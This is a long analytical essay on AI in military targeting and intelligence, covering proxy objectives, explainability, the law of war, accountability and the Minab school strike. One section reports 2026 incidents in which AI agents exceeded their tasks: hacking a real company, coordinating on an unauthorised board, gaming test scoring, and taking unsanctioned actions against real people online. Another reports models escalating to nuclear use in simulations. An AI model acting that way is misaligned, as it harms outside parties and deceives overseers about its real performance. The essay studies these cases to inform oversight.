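Overall accuracy would hide the problem. The model classifies 9,790 of the 10,000 reports correctly, or 97.9%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

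More training on the same records would not help. A better model might also flag 200 reports but find 40 of the threats. The analysts escalated only 20 real threats, so at least 20 of the better model's flags would be on reports they did not escalate, and it could match at most 180 of their 200 escalations, or 90%. The engineers would see the score drop from 100% to 90% and probably reject the model that finds twice as many threats.

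Most explanations an officer could ask for would not reveal any of this. Feature attribution might show that a report's score rose because it mentioned missiles and came from a trusted source. That would accurately explain why the model predicted an escalation, and it would look sensible because those were the analysts' own reasons. A counterfactual explanation would have the same weakness. A language model asked to justify the flag could write a persuasive paragraph about the threat.

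Attribution would help if the analysts' habits were odd enough to look wrong when displayed. For example, if they had escalated more reports on the day before the weekly briefing, the day of the week might appear as a reason.

The most useful explanation is one sentence about what the engineers built the model to predict: "This score predicts whether an analyst would have escalated the report." Writing it takes almost no effort and requires no access to the network's internals. An officer who reads it knows that the score is not the probability of a threat. To find out how much the two differ, the agency has to compare past flags with what happened.

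No explanation of a flag can reveal the 30 threats that the model missed. The agency could have staff read a random sample of unflagged reports, but the threats are so rare that a sample of 300 would have about a 39% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would have to read about 930. In reality, nobody would know that there were 50 threats until much later, if at all. If analysts read only what the model flags, next year's training records will have the same gaps.

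### What a human team has in common

A good staff avoids many of these faults without writing anything down. Its members have a shared mental model, that is, similar ideas of the task, the goal, who does what and what is off limits. A night-shift analyst who knows that the day shift has already reported a convoy will look for what has changed since, even if nobody asked her to.

Armies add a short written statement to their orders called the commander's intent. It explains why an operation is taking place and what the situation should look like when it ends, so that subordinates can depart from the plan when circumstances change. For example, a unit may have orders to destroy a bridge by dawn to stop enemy tanks from crossing. If the lieutenant finds at midnight that the tanks have already crossed, she can see that the order no longer serves its purpose. A planning system whose objective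 is to destroy the bridge would still rank plans by how reliably they destroy it.

An operator can paste the commander's intent into a language model's instructions, and this probably helps. But a statement of intent is short because its readers share years of training. The model has learned much of the same background from its training texts, but the operator can't tell in advance which parts will affect the answer.

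Psychologists measure shared mental models by questioning each team member separately. They often ask members to rate how closely different aspects of the work are related, then correlate the ratings. John Mathieu and colleagues did this in 2000 with two-person teams on a flight simulator. Teams whose ratings agreed more closely generally worked together better and performed better. Because two people can share the same mistake, researchers also have to check the ratings against an expert's or against the facts.

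A language model can fill in the same questionnaire, but its ratings may not match how it ranks reports. Operators must learn about a machine mostly from what it shows them and how it behaves. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warned that operators would find it increasingly hard to keep their understanding of a system accurate as it learns and changes.

That review's expert committee distinguished display transparency from explainability. A transparent display shows what the system is doing now, including its goals, plans and progress, while an explanation gives the reasons for something it has already done. The committee expected officers to rely on the display during fast-moving operations, and expected explanations mainly to improve their understanding for next time.

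Some of the evidence for such displays was encouraging. In a 2016 experiment that the committee cites, Mercado and colleagues added a software agent's reasoning to the screen, and people became better at telling its good advice from its bad. They accepted good advice 11% more often and rejected bad advice 12% more often. Adding the agent's uncertainty increased correct acceptance by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%.

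But the studies displayed such different kinds of information that the committee could not say which kind officers need most. It wanted better ways to show that a system is close to the limits of its competence, especially when the system cannot detect this itself. It also called for research into what information a machine needs about its human teammates and how changes in the rules of engagement affect the team. A system that receives new rules as a line of text may not apply them as broadly as staff who have discussed them.

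### Matching a system to a particular medic

DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of people whom others trust. The programme deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that ordinary evaluation does not work for such decisions because it requires people to agree on the answers first.

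Researchers describe a decision-maker by a few attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides triage scenarios in which each possible answer reflects a high or low value of an attribute such as risk aversion. A demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025) shows that adjusting one attribute can change a language model's decision. A thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unadjusted model selects the thief for treatment first, but when instructed to give great weight to moral desert, it selects the other person.

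Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, splits the decision into two steps. Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a language model that scores each option on the attributes and a separate statistical model that turns the scores into a recommendation. An officer who disagrees with the recommendation can see whether the scores or the weights caused the disagreement, but the scores still come from a black box.

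The best public results are in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by the programme's evaluators, McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured how far each participant favoured their own safety, patients from their own unit, patients who were not to blame for the situation, and searching for more casualties over treating the ones already found. Participants then judged decisions by an untuned AI system and by systems tuned to be closer to or further from their own answers.

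When participants had to delegate to either the matched system or the untuned one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. They also trusted a system more if its decisions resembled theirs, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Other factors, perhaps the quality of the decisions or the person's general attitude to AI, explained most of it.

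These results show that researchers can bring a system's priorities closer to a given person's and that people tend to prefer the result, but not that patients would do better. The forced choice also didn't include a human colleague, so the 85% doesn't measure the share of decisions medics would hand to a machine.

A system that shares one person's goals can also conflict with the rules everyone else follows. The evaluators measured loyalty to one's own unit because it affects how people behave, but they did not recommend it. The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first, so a system that copied a medic who favoured his own unit would break the law even though it shared his goals.

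The programme has since moved to cybersecurity. Its second phase began in April 2025 and aims for "human-off-the-loop" delegation, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Kitware also writes that DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions, up from 60% in the first phase. Like the usage figures in Hegseth's memo, the delegation rate is a proxy, since it would also rise if operators stopped looking for mistakes.

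### Four kinds of limit

Operators also need to know what a system will not do and why. They can easily confuse the reasons because several look the same on a screen.

| Source of the limit | Who sets it | What happens when the system reaches it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The model usually declines, but unusual wording may get round it | A new model version |
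| Instruction | Whoever writes the text that the model receives | The model usually complies, but may misread or overlook it | An edit to the text |
| Technical permission | The network's administrator | The action fails, whatever the model attempts | New access rights, or a flaw in the software |
| Contract | The supplier and the buyer | Nothing happens in the software, though someone may object later | A new agreement, or a court |

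An officer may mistake an instruction for a technical barrier. If an AI agent has never contacted anyone outside the headquarters, the officer may assume that it can't. But the network may allow outside contact, and the only limit may be a sentence in the agent's instructions. A technician who shortens those instructions could then remove the limit without noticing.

Operators make a similar mistake when they rely on a model's refusals. A model may decline to name individuals in a crowd because of its training, but next month's model might not. A contract gives even less protection at the moment of use. The two restrictions in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon existed only as written terms, so no software would have stopped an officer who ignored them.

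The most dangerous error in intelligence work may be mistaking a lack of access for a lack of evidence. For example, an analyst asks an AI agent for reports linking a ship to weapons smuggling. The agent has no access to the compartment that holds them, so its search returns nothing and its summary reads "no reporting found". The analyst concludes that the agency has no such reports. A better display would list the databases the agent could not open.

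Operators can sort out most of these cases by asking what would happen if the model attempted the action anyway. If the network would block it, the limit does not depend on the model's behaviour. If operators are relying on the model not to try, someone needs to have tested that it won't, and to test it again after every update.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In 2026 some AI agents went well beyond what people had asked of them. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research,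 both AI safety organisations.

In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved. He describes days of joint effort to get the test's scoring software to accept cheats. The testers wanted to know how well the agents could solve the problems, but the agents pursued the score, which was only a proxy for that.

A case in Britain had more to do with limits. On 28 July, its AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's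 *AI agents went rogue again*.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most the models could do. The agents therefore did not break out of anything. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In the table's terms, training limits were weaker than usual, permissions were wide and the instructions were incomplete. The testers presumably took it for granted that an exercise should not affect people outside it.

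Neither of these was a military deployment. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI asked readers to interpret its results with "caution and nuance", and that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, comes from one hacking challenge with safeguards off. It can't be applied to an agent that summarises supply reports on a classified network, where permissions are probably much narrower.

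The incidents give a headquarters reason not to assume that a capable agent will recognise an obvious limit and keep to it. A narrower network reduces what an agent can reach, but the agent may still misuse what remains. For example, a planning agent with access to other units' schedules could alter one to make its own plan work. Testers would have to look for such misuse in the system the military intends to field, with its real tools and permissions.

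### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations test whether models hold back when nobody has spelled out the limits. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

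No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The scenario set a deadline in 12 of the games, and this seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of other differences between scenarios.

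The study's most quoted number, 95%, needs careful reading because it is reported as a measure of two different things. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives it as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. In the paper's main results, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels. Individual models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. Both uses of the 95% figure could be right, because the press release's figure includes any game in which either side used a weapon.

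Random accidents in the game also replaced some of the models' moves with more aggressive ones. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that the study's totals include their results. This is a fair complaint about the charts. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, as Payne notes, though in each case the model had already chosen an extreme move. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

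Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* adds that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. These objections matter most to historians and strategists, but a staff officer who asks a model for options needs to know how models behave.

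League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, offer another explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, even after the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

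League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say themselves that the result is only suggestive. Their players could also write any move, while Payne's chose from a menu. But if they are right, the escalation came from a goal without a stated limit. An officer could create the same conditions by asking a model for the plan most likely to "resolve the crisis in our favour" and assuming that the model would rule out nuclear weapons.

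A much larger study suggests that how researchers pose the problem matters a great deal. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They changed the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each model every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, while they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

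GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's. Some of the contrast is arithmetic, since a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. Even a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 20% over 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games:

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

But GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in all of those games, so the opponent, the deadline and the prospect of defeat probably account for much of the difference.

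For anyone seeking advice from such a model, its inconsistency may matter more than its average response. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If two officers asked the same question, only one might be advised to threaten a nuclear strike, and neither would know about the difference unless they compared answers.

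Asking a model the same question several times exposes this inconsistency, but consistent answers can still be bad. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear policies.

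Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. An earlier wargame, reported in *Human vs. Machine*, included 107 national security experts. Jensen and colleagues summarise it as showing that models can be more aggressive than experts and that the models' responses shift when the scenario changes. Its models date from 2024, so it is poor evidence about how today's models compare with people.

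### Operators who misjudge the system

Even if a system had the right goals, its operators could be wrong about what it can do. They might use it for tasks it does badly, or check its work in the wrong places. Letting them see more of the system's workings may not correct this. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people who saw an inspectable graph were more willing to hand over control. But the graph did not reliably improve the match between how much they trusted the system and how much they delegated to it. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, and the study's measure of mismatch did not reflect whether the system deserved the trust.

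Updates can make the problem worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate update can harm the joint performance of a person and a machine. Suppose a launcher detector makes ten errors in 100 pictures, all in snow. An officer who has learned this checks the snowy pictures carefully and catches eight of the errors, so two get through. The supplier then delivers a version that makes only six errors, all at dusk. The officer still focuses on snowy pictures and catches only one error, so five get through instead of two.

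A supplier could reduce the harm by listing the kinds of cases in which the new version does worse than the old one. Before each update goes live, a headquarters could also test what its officers know by showing them 100 past cases and asking them to predict where the system will fail. An officer who predicted success every time would be right in 94 cases with the new detector, so the headquarters should count how many of the six failures each officer predicted.

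## Who is accountable for a decision that cannot be explained?

An officer who misjudges where a detector fails may approve a strike on the wrong vehicle. Suppose the launcher at the edge of the wood was really a grain truck under a net, and the strike killed its driver. His family may want to know why the staff believed it was a launcher. They may want someone to be punished or to pay compensation. They may also want the army to correct the fault before it kills someone else. People call all three demands accountability, but each requires different knowledge about the machine.

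The commander can give good reasons without knowing how the detector works if she also had an intercepted call or a radar track. If the yellow box was her only evidence, her reasons are no better than the detector's record in similar conditions.

Blame depends mostly on what people knew, or should have known, when they acted. An investigator needs to see the test results and any warnings, and find out who received them. The results and warnings describe how the detector behaves, so the investigator rarely has to look inside the network.

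Correcting the fault can require much more explanation than assigning blame, so an inquiry could fairly punish an officer without making the detector any safer. An engineer has to find out whether the network responded to the net, the truck's outline or its shadow, because retraining on the wrong one may change nothing. In the meantime, a headquarters can stop using the detector over farmland.

### What the law of war requires

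The first duty is to take precautions before attacking. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

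"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty grows with the time and tools available. Suppose a staff has 1,000 buildings on its target list, three of which have become civilian since they were last checked. Comparing each building with a recent public map takes five minutes and would reveal two of the three. The whole check takes about 83 hours, or 42 hours for each wrongful strike it prevents. Twenty reviewers could finish it in about four hours. A commander could hardly call that infeasible for buildings that will still be there tomorrow, and reaching this conclusion does not require explaining a neural network.

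Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to much of northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. An American military tribunal acquitted him in 1948 on the charge concerning this destruction, because the situation as he honestly saw it could have justified it. Software now produces much of the information a commander sees. If a summary omits that a photograph is seven years old, the target may look legitimate to her. Her defence then depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the summary without asking when the photograph was taken.

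The second duty is to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of the same treaty, states must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers assess a missile when its design is largely settled, but a supplier may replace a language model every few months. It is also unclear whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a means of warfare.

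At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Britain's delegate proposed a new review whenever a change to a weapon has "a material impact" on how it identifies, selects and engages targets, according to the automatic, unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is sensible, but someone has to test an update to learn whether its impact is material. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, accordingly include oversight throughout a system's life among their remedies.

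Command responsibility does not fit software well. Under this doctrine, superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A detector cannot commit a crime, so when it mistakes a truck for a launcher, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander was directly at fault. For war crimes, that generally means showing intent or, in some courts, recklessness. Carelessness alone may lead to discipline but is rarely enough for a conviction.

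### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. Its central rule, as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), is that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

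American officials have long said that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control. A ship's captain can exercise it by deciding when to switch on a defensive gun that then fires by itself. The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. A Pentagon official nevertheless told Bloomberg that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That assurance covers current practice, which the department could change without violating its directive.

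The 2023 directive calls for appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. But "relevant personnel" could mean an engineer at a test range rather than the officer in combat, and the directive sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful.

The directive's scope is another difficulty. It covers functions such as cueing and ranking targets when they belong to a weapon system, but it is much less clear whether it covers a separate platform such as Maven. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people do not even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

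President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did so or what any update contains. If it did not, the 2023 rules presumably still apply. A new version could drop the passage on explanation or extend it to software that only recommends targets. Extending it would matter more to most officers who use AI.

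### The UN talks that dropped explainability

Governments came close to agreeing on similar wording internationally. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their July 2026 draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC saw these requirements as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

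Delegates disagreed about what terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" meant. Mexico welcomed the terms as a foundation for human control and accountability. Australia wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately", because it cared whether people understood a weapon well enough to use it lawfully. Britain said that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning. Its delegate understood "traceable" as the ability to reconstruct a system's data, life cycle and decision logic, not to trace a weapon back to an accountable person. Under that definition, a complete software log would meet the requirement even if it didn't record who approved the strike. Britain proposed to keep only "explainable" and apply it to people who make decisions about a system's development and use.

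The chair tried to save the paragraph by adding definitions. According to another United Nations transcript, he also softened it so that states would only have to ensure that a system *can* be understood, because nobody can ensure that a person understands it. This is reasonable drafting, but a system that specialists can understand after a month of study may still be opaque to the officer using it.

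Despite the definitions, the text that the experts finished in the early hours of 5 September omitted all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The organisation complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened widely supported provisions, but it does not say which country had the four terms removed. The text kept the principle that compliance with international law requires human judgement and control. Turkey put on record its understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, according to a third United Nations transcript.

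In November, the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. States that want explainability back can argue for it in the new talks, but they now have to get it added to a text rather than defend existing wording.

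Even a treaty with the original wording might not have helped the officer using Maven, because the talks concern weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that proposes a target and waits for approval would probably not be covered.

### If nobody could have foreseen the error

Some philosophers think that learning machines can do things for which no one can fairly be held responsible, and that better rules cannot fix this. In 2004 Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. He argued that when a machine changes its behaviour through learning, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to blame them for it.

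Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007 by asking who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could behave unexpectedly. The commander ordered its use but did not choose that target and could not have predicted it. The machine selected the target, but punishing it would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

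The usual reply to Sparrow's argument is that the fault lies in the decision to deploy. A commander who knows a detector's error rate can expect it to misidentify some vehicles, even though she cannot tell which ones. She is like an employer who sends out lorries with worn brakes and cannot say which one will crash. Sparrow's argument requires the error to be unforeseeable, but very often only the details of the error are unforeseeable.

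How much a commander is to blame depends on what she had been told. In the case of the grain truck under a net, if testers had warned her that nets confuse the detector and she still used it over farmland at harvest, much of the blame is hers. If the warning stayed in a contractor's file, the people who failed to pass it on are probably more to blame. If nobody tested the detector on nets, an investigator should ask why, since armies have hidden vehicles under them for a century.

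Suppose instead that the detector had passed thousands of varied trials, including many with nets, and failed because of a combination of light, dust and angle that nobody had reason to test. She also had other evidence that supported its result. Then there may be nobody to blame. The same is true of some mistakes that careful people make without software, and the law of war has never treated every mistaken attack as a crime.

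A responsibility gap therefore exists, but it is narrower than Sparrow suggests. Opacity widens this gap in practice, since prosecutors find it harder to prove what a commander should have known about a system that its own makers do not understand. Opacity could also reward ignorance, because if a lack of test results excused a commander, an army could protect its officers by not testing. The reply to Sparrow works only if using an untested system for a grave decision counts as a fault in itself.

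To bear responsibility for using a system, a commander must at a minimum know roughly how often it fails in conditions like the current ones, which cases it handles worst, and who is likely to catch its mistakes. She also needs the authority to refuse to use it. Naval officers usually have this knowledge and authority for a Tomahawk missile. An officer who receives a new language model 30 days after its public release may have almost none of either, and if her superiors ordered her to use it, most of the responsibility moves to them.

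Armies may be tempted to leave responsibility with the person who reviews the targets. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer with a few minutes per target could easily become one, because her name is on the approval.

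Compensation does not have to wait for any of this. States are already responsible under international law for violations by their armed forces, whether or not a court convicts anyone. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should also be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual was at fault. The driver's family would not have to prove anyone's state of mind. This liability would give armies a financial reason to test their systems, but a payment would not explain the decision, and it may come from a budget that the people who chose the system never deal with.

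### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School is the most serious recent case in which people have asked these questions. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran. The school was in the southern city of Minab, next to a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

Accounts of the death toll differ. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gives a total of 168. Bloomberg's report on targeting doctrine gives an estimated 120 children killed. These figures may not be independent, and the Pentagon has published no findings to compare with them.

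American military investigators concluded early on that US forces were probably responsible for the strike on the Minab elementary school, and their preliminary finding blamed outdated intelligence. A source close to the White House later told the television channel NewsNation that the cause was "bad intel; old maps", according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*. In June President Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. The Pentagon raised its inquiry to a higher level. In July *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (Mabourakh, 2026) claimed that the inquiry had finished and accused the administration of stonewalling. A week later, Press TV reported that a key intelligence review was still incomplete. The Pentagon had still published nothing by mid-September.

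A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike, and no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It called the attack indiscriminate and a war crime. In its view, the United States was reckless, not just negligent, in failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military target, because it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

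"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission did not convict anyone. The mission also described intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which is a different sort of error from an old map. Both accounts may be right, since staff could have had a recent report about the commander and an outdated file on the building.

American forces used Maven and other AI tools in the campaign, but public evidence neither shows nor rules out that a model proposed the school as a target, ranked it or summarised its file. A model might have prevented the strike if it had searched the separate tool where the analyst's 2019 note on the building was reportedly stored, but it could not have found the note by searching only the official target database.

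Investigators with access to the right records could settle most of this:

| Possible role of AI | Record that would confirm it or rule it out |
|---|---|
| A model proposed the building | The target's first entry, with its date, author and any detection attached |
| A model moved an old target up the list | The rankings before and after, with the inputs and model version |
| A model summarised the file and left out its age | The prompt, the documents the model received and the summary |
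| An automated check passed the building | The result of the check and the date of the map it used |
| No model was involved | Complete logs from every AI tool, with no trace of the target |

The last row is the hardest to establish, because a search that finds no records proves nothing if some of the tools kept no logs. This was apparently the problem with the 2024 strikes in Iraq, where the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

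The UN mission did not need any of these records to assign fault to the United States, because it based its case on what the people responsible failed to verify. Identifying which individuals were reckless would take more evidence, and how to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. Engineers should connect the two databases if they were never connected, but that would not help if the cause was a summary that left out a date.

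### When the output is an intelligence report

Intelligence analysts already have to give reasons for their judgements. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, which dates from 2015, requires them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must explain how uncertain their judgements are and what could change them, and separate what the intelligence says from what they assume. They must also consider alternatives and argue clearly. A companion directive, ICD 206, requires citations that let a reader trace a claim to its source.

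The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%, so others can score an analyst's "very likely" judgements against what happens. A language model may write the same words because they are common in such reports. An agency could test whether the model's usage matches the directive by collecting 200 of its "very likely" judgements and checking whether between 160 and 190 came true.

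These standards could have exposed the mistake in the report about the Chinese ship without anyone knowing why the model made it. A proper source description would have revealed that a chatbot had combined open sources with signals intelligence. A reader could then have asked whether either mentioned nuclear components. If neither did, the claim was the chatbot's own inference, and the analyst should have labelled it as a judgement. Officials might then have stopped the operation before the aircraft took off.

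Analysts must treat the model as a method, not as a source. Citing "AI analysis" as evidence is like citing a search engine. The analyst should cite the original material, such as a ship's manifest or an intercept, and describe in a separate note what the model did with it. If the model drew a conclusion that the analyst cannot reproduce from the documents, the analyst should disclose that in the report, since a reader may want to give the conclusion less weight.

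Agencies have published less about how they label text that a model drafted. An ethics framework that the US intelligence agencies issued in 2020 advises staff to document a system's purpose, limits, versions and tests, but it is guidance and predates today's chatbots. In two known cases, the ship report and the reports to Israeli leaders, readers did not learn how the intelligence was produced. A blanket label would be a poor remedy, because readers will stop noticing the words "AI-assisted" once most reports carry them. A more useful label would show whether the model translated a document, summarised it or judged what it means, because an error in each task calls for a different check.

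Supervisors review reports before release, and the 2004 law that created the post of director of national intelligence also requires regular reviews of finished analysis. A report written by a language model may easily pass a reviewer who checks only the prose, since models are best at imitating clear argument and confident sourcing, so the reviewer would have to open a few of the citations. Directive 203 applies to analytic products, and a report that an operational headquarters writes in a hurry may not receive the same review.

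### Who can demand an explanation

The Pentagon's inspector general can require the department to hand over records and can interview its staff. The defense secretary may block an inquiry that would expose operational plans or intelligence if he judges doing so necessary for national security, though Congress must be notified. Inspectors could test the department's records before a disaster by picking 100 approved targets at random and trying to reconstruct each decision. If the records were incomplete for 30 of them, the department would know that it might be unable to explain a future mistake.

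Victims of a strike usually get little help from American courts. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. Its owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess a military decision that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence.

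Other people have a better chance of learning how a system was tested. Judge Rita Lin obtained a detailed account of how the Pentagon tests Claude because Anthropic had sued over a contract dispute. An officer facing a court-martial may have an even stronger claim to such evidence. To argue that she reasonably relied on a system, she needs its test results and the output she saw. Military rules allow the government to offer summaries of classified evidence instead, but a judge who finds that this would make the trial unfair can dismiss charges. Prosecutors who cannot explain a system may therefore struggle to convict the person who used it.

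Legislators can hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to funding, but the officials who brief them may not understand the model either, as Ashley Deeks warns in her account of the double black box. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would help establish who is accountable for a strike, but it would not by itself enable that person to explain the decision. Congress might do more for explanation with a more modest change to the report on civilian casualties from its operations that the Pentagon has been legally required to produce each year since 2017. It could ask the Pentagon to state, for each incident, whether an AI system contributed and which records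 support the answer.

### What a sufficient record contains

All of these investigators would depend on what somebody chose to save at the time. A sufficient record would cover seven things:

| What to keep | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| The data, with dates | Whether a picture or database entry was out of date |
| The model version and settings | Which model ran, and what tests it had passed |
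| The prompt, with any hidden instructions and retrieved documents | Whether a loaded question or a missing file affected the answer |
| The full output | What the model produced before anyone edited it |
| What the human saw | Whether a warning or a date reached the screen |
| The time taken and the files opened | Whether the officer had a chance to check |
| The changes made, and by whom | Whether the error came from the model or from a later edit |

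The prompt needs particular care in logging because the operator usually types only part of it, and the software may add standing instructions and a dozen documents from a search. If the log keeps only what the operator typed, nobody can tell whether the model failed to use the 2019 note or never received it.

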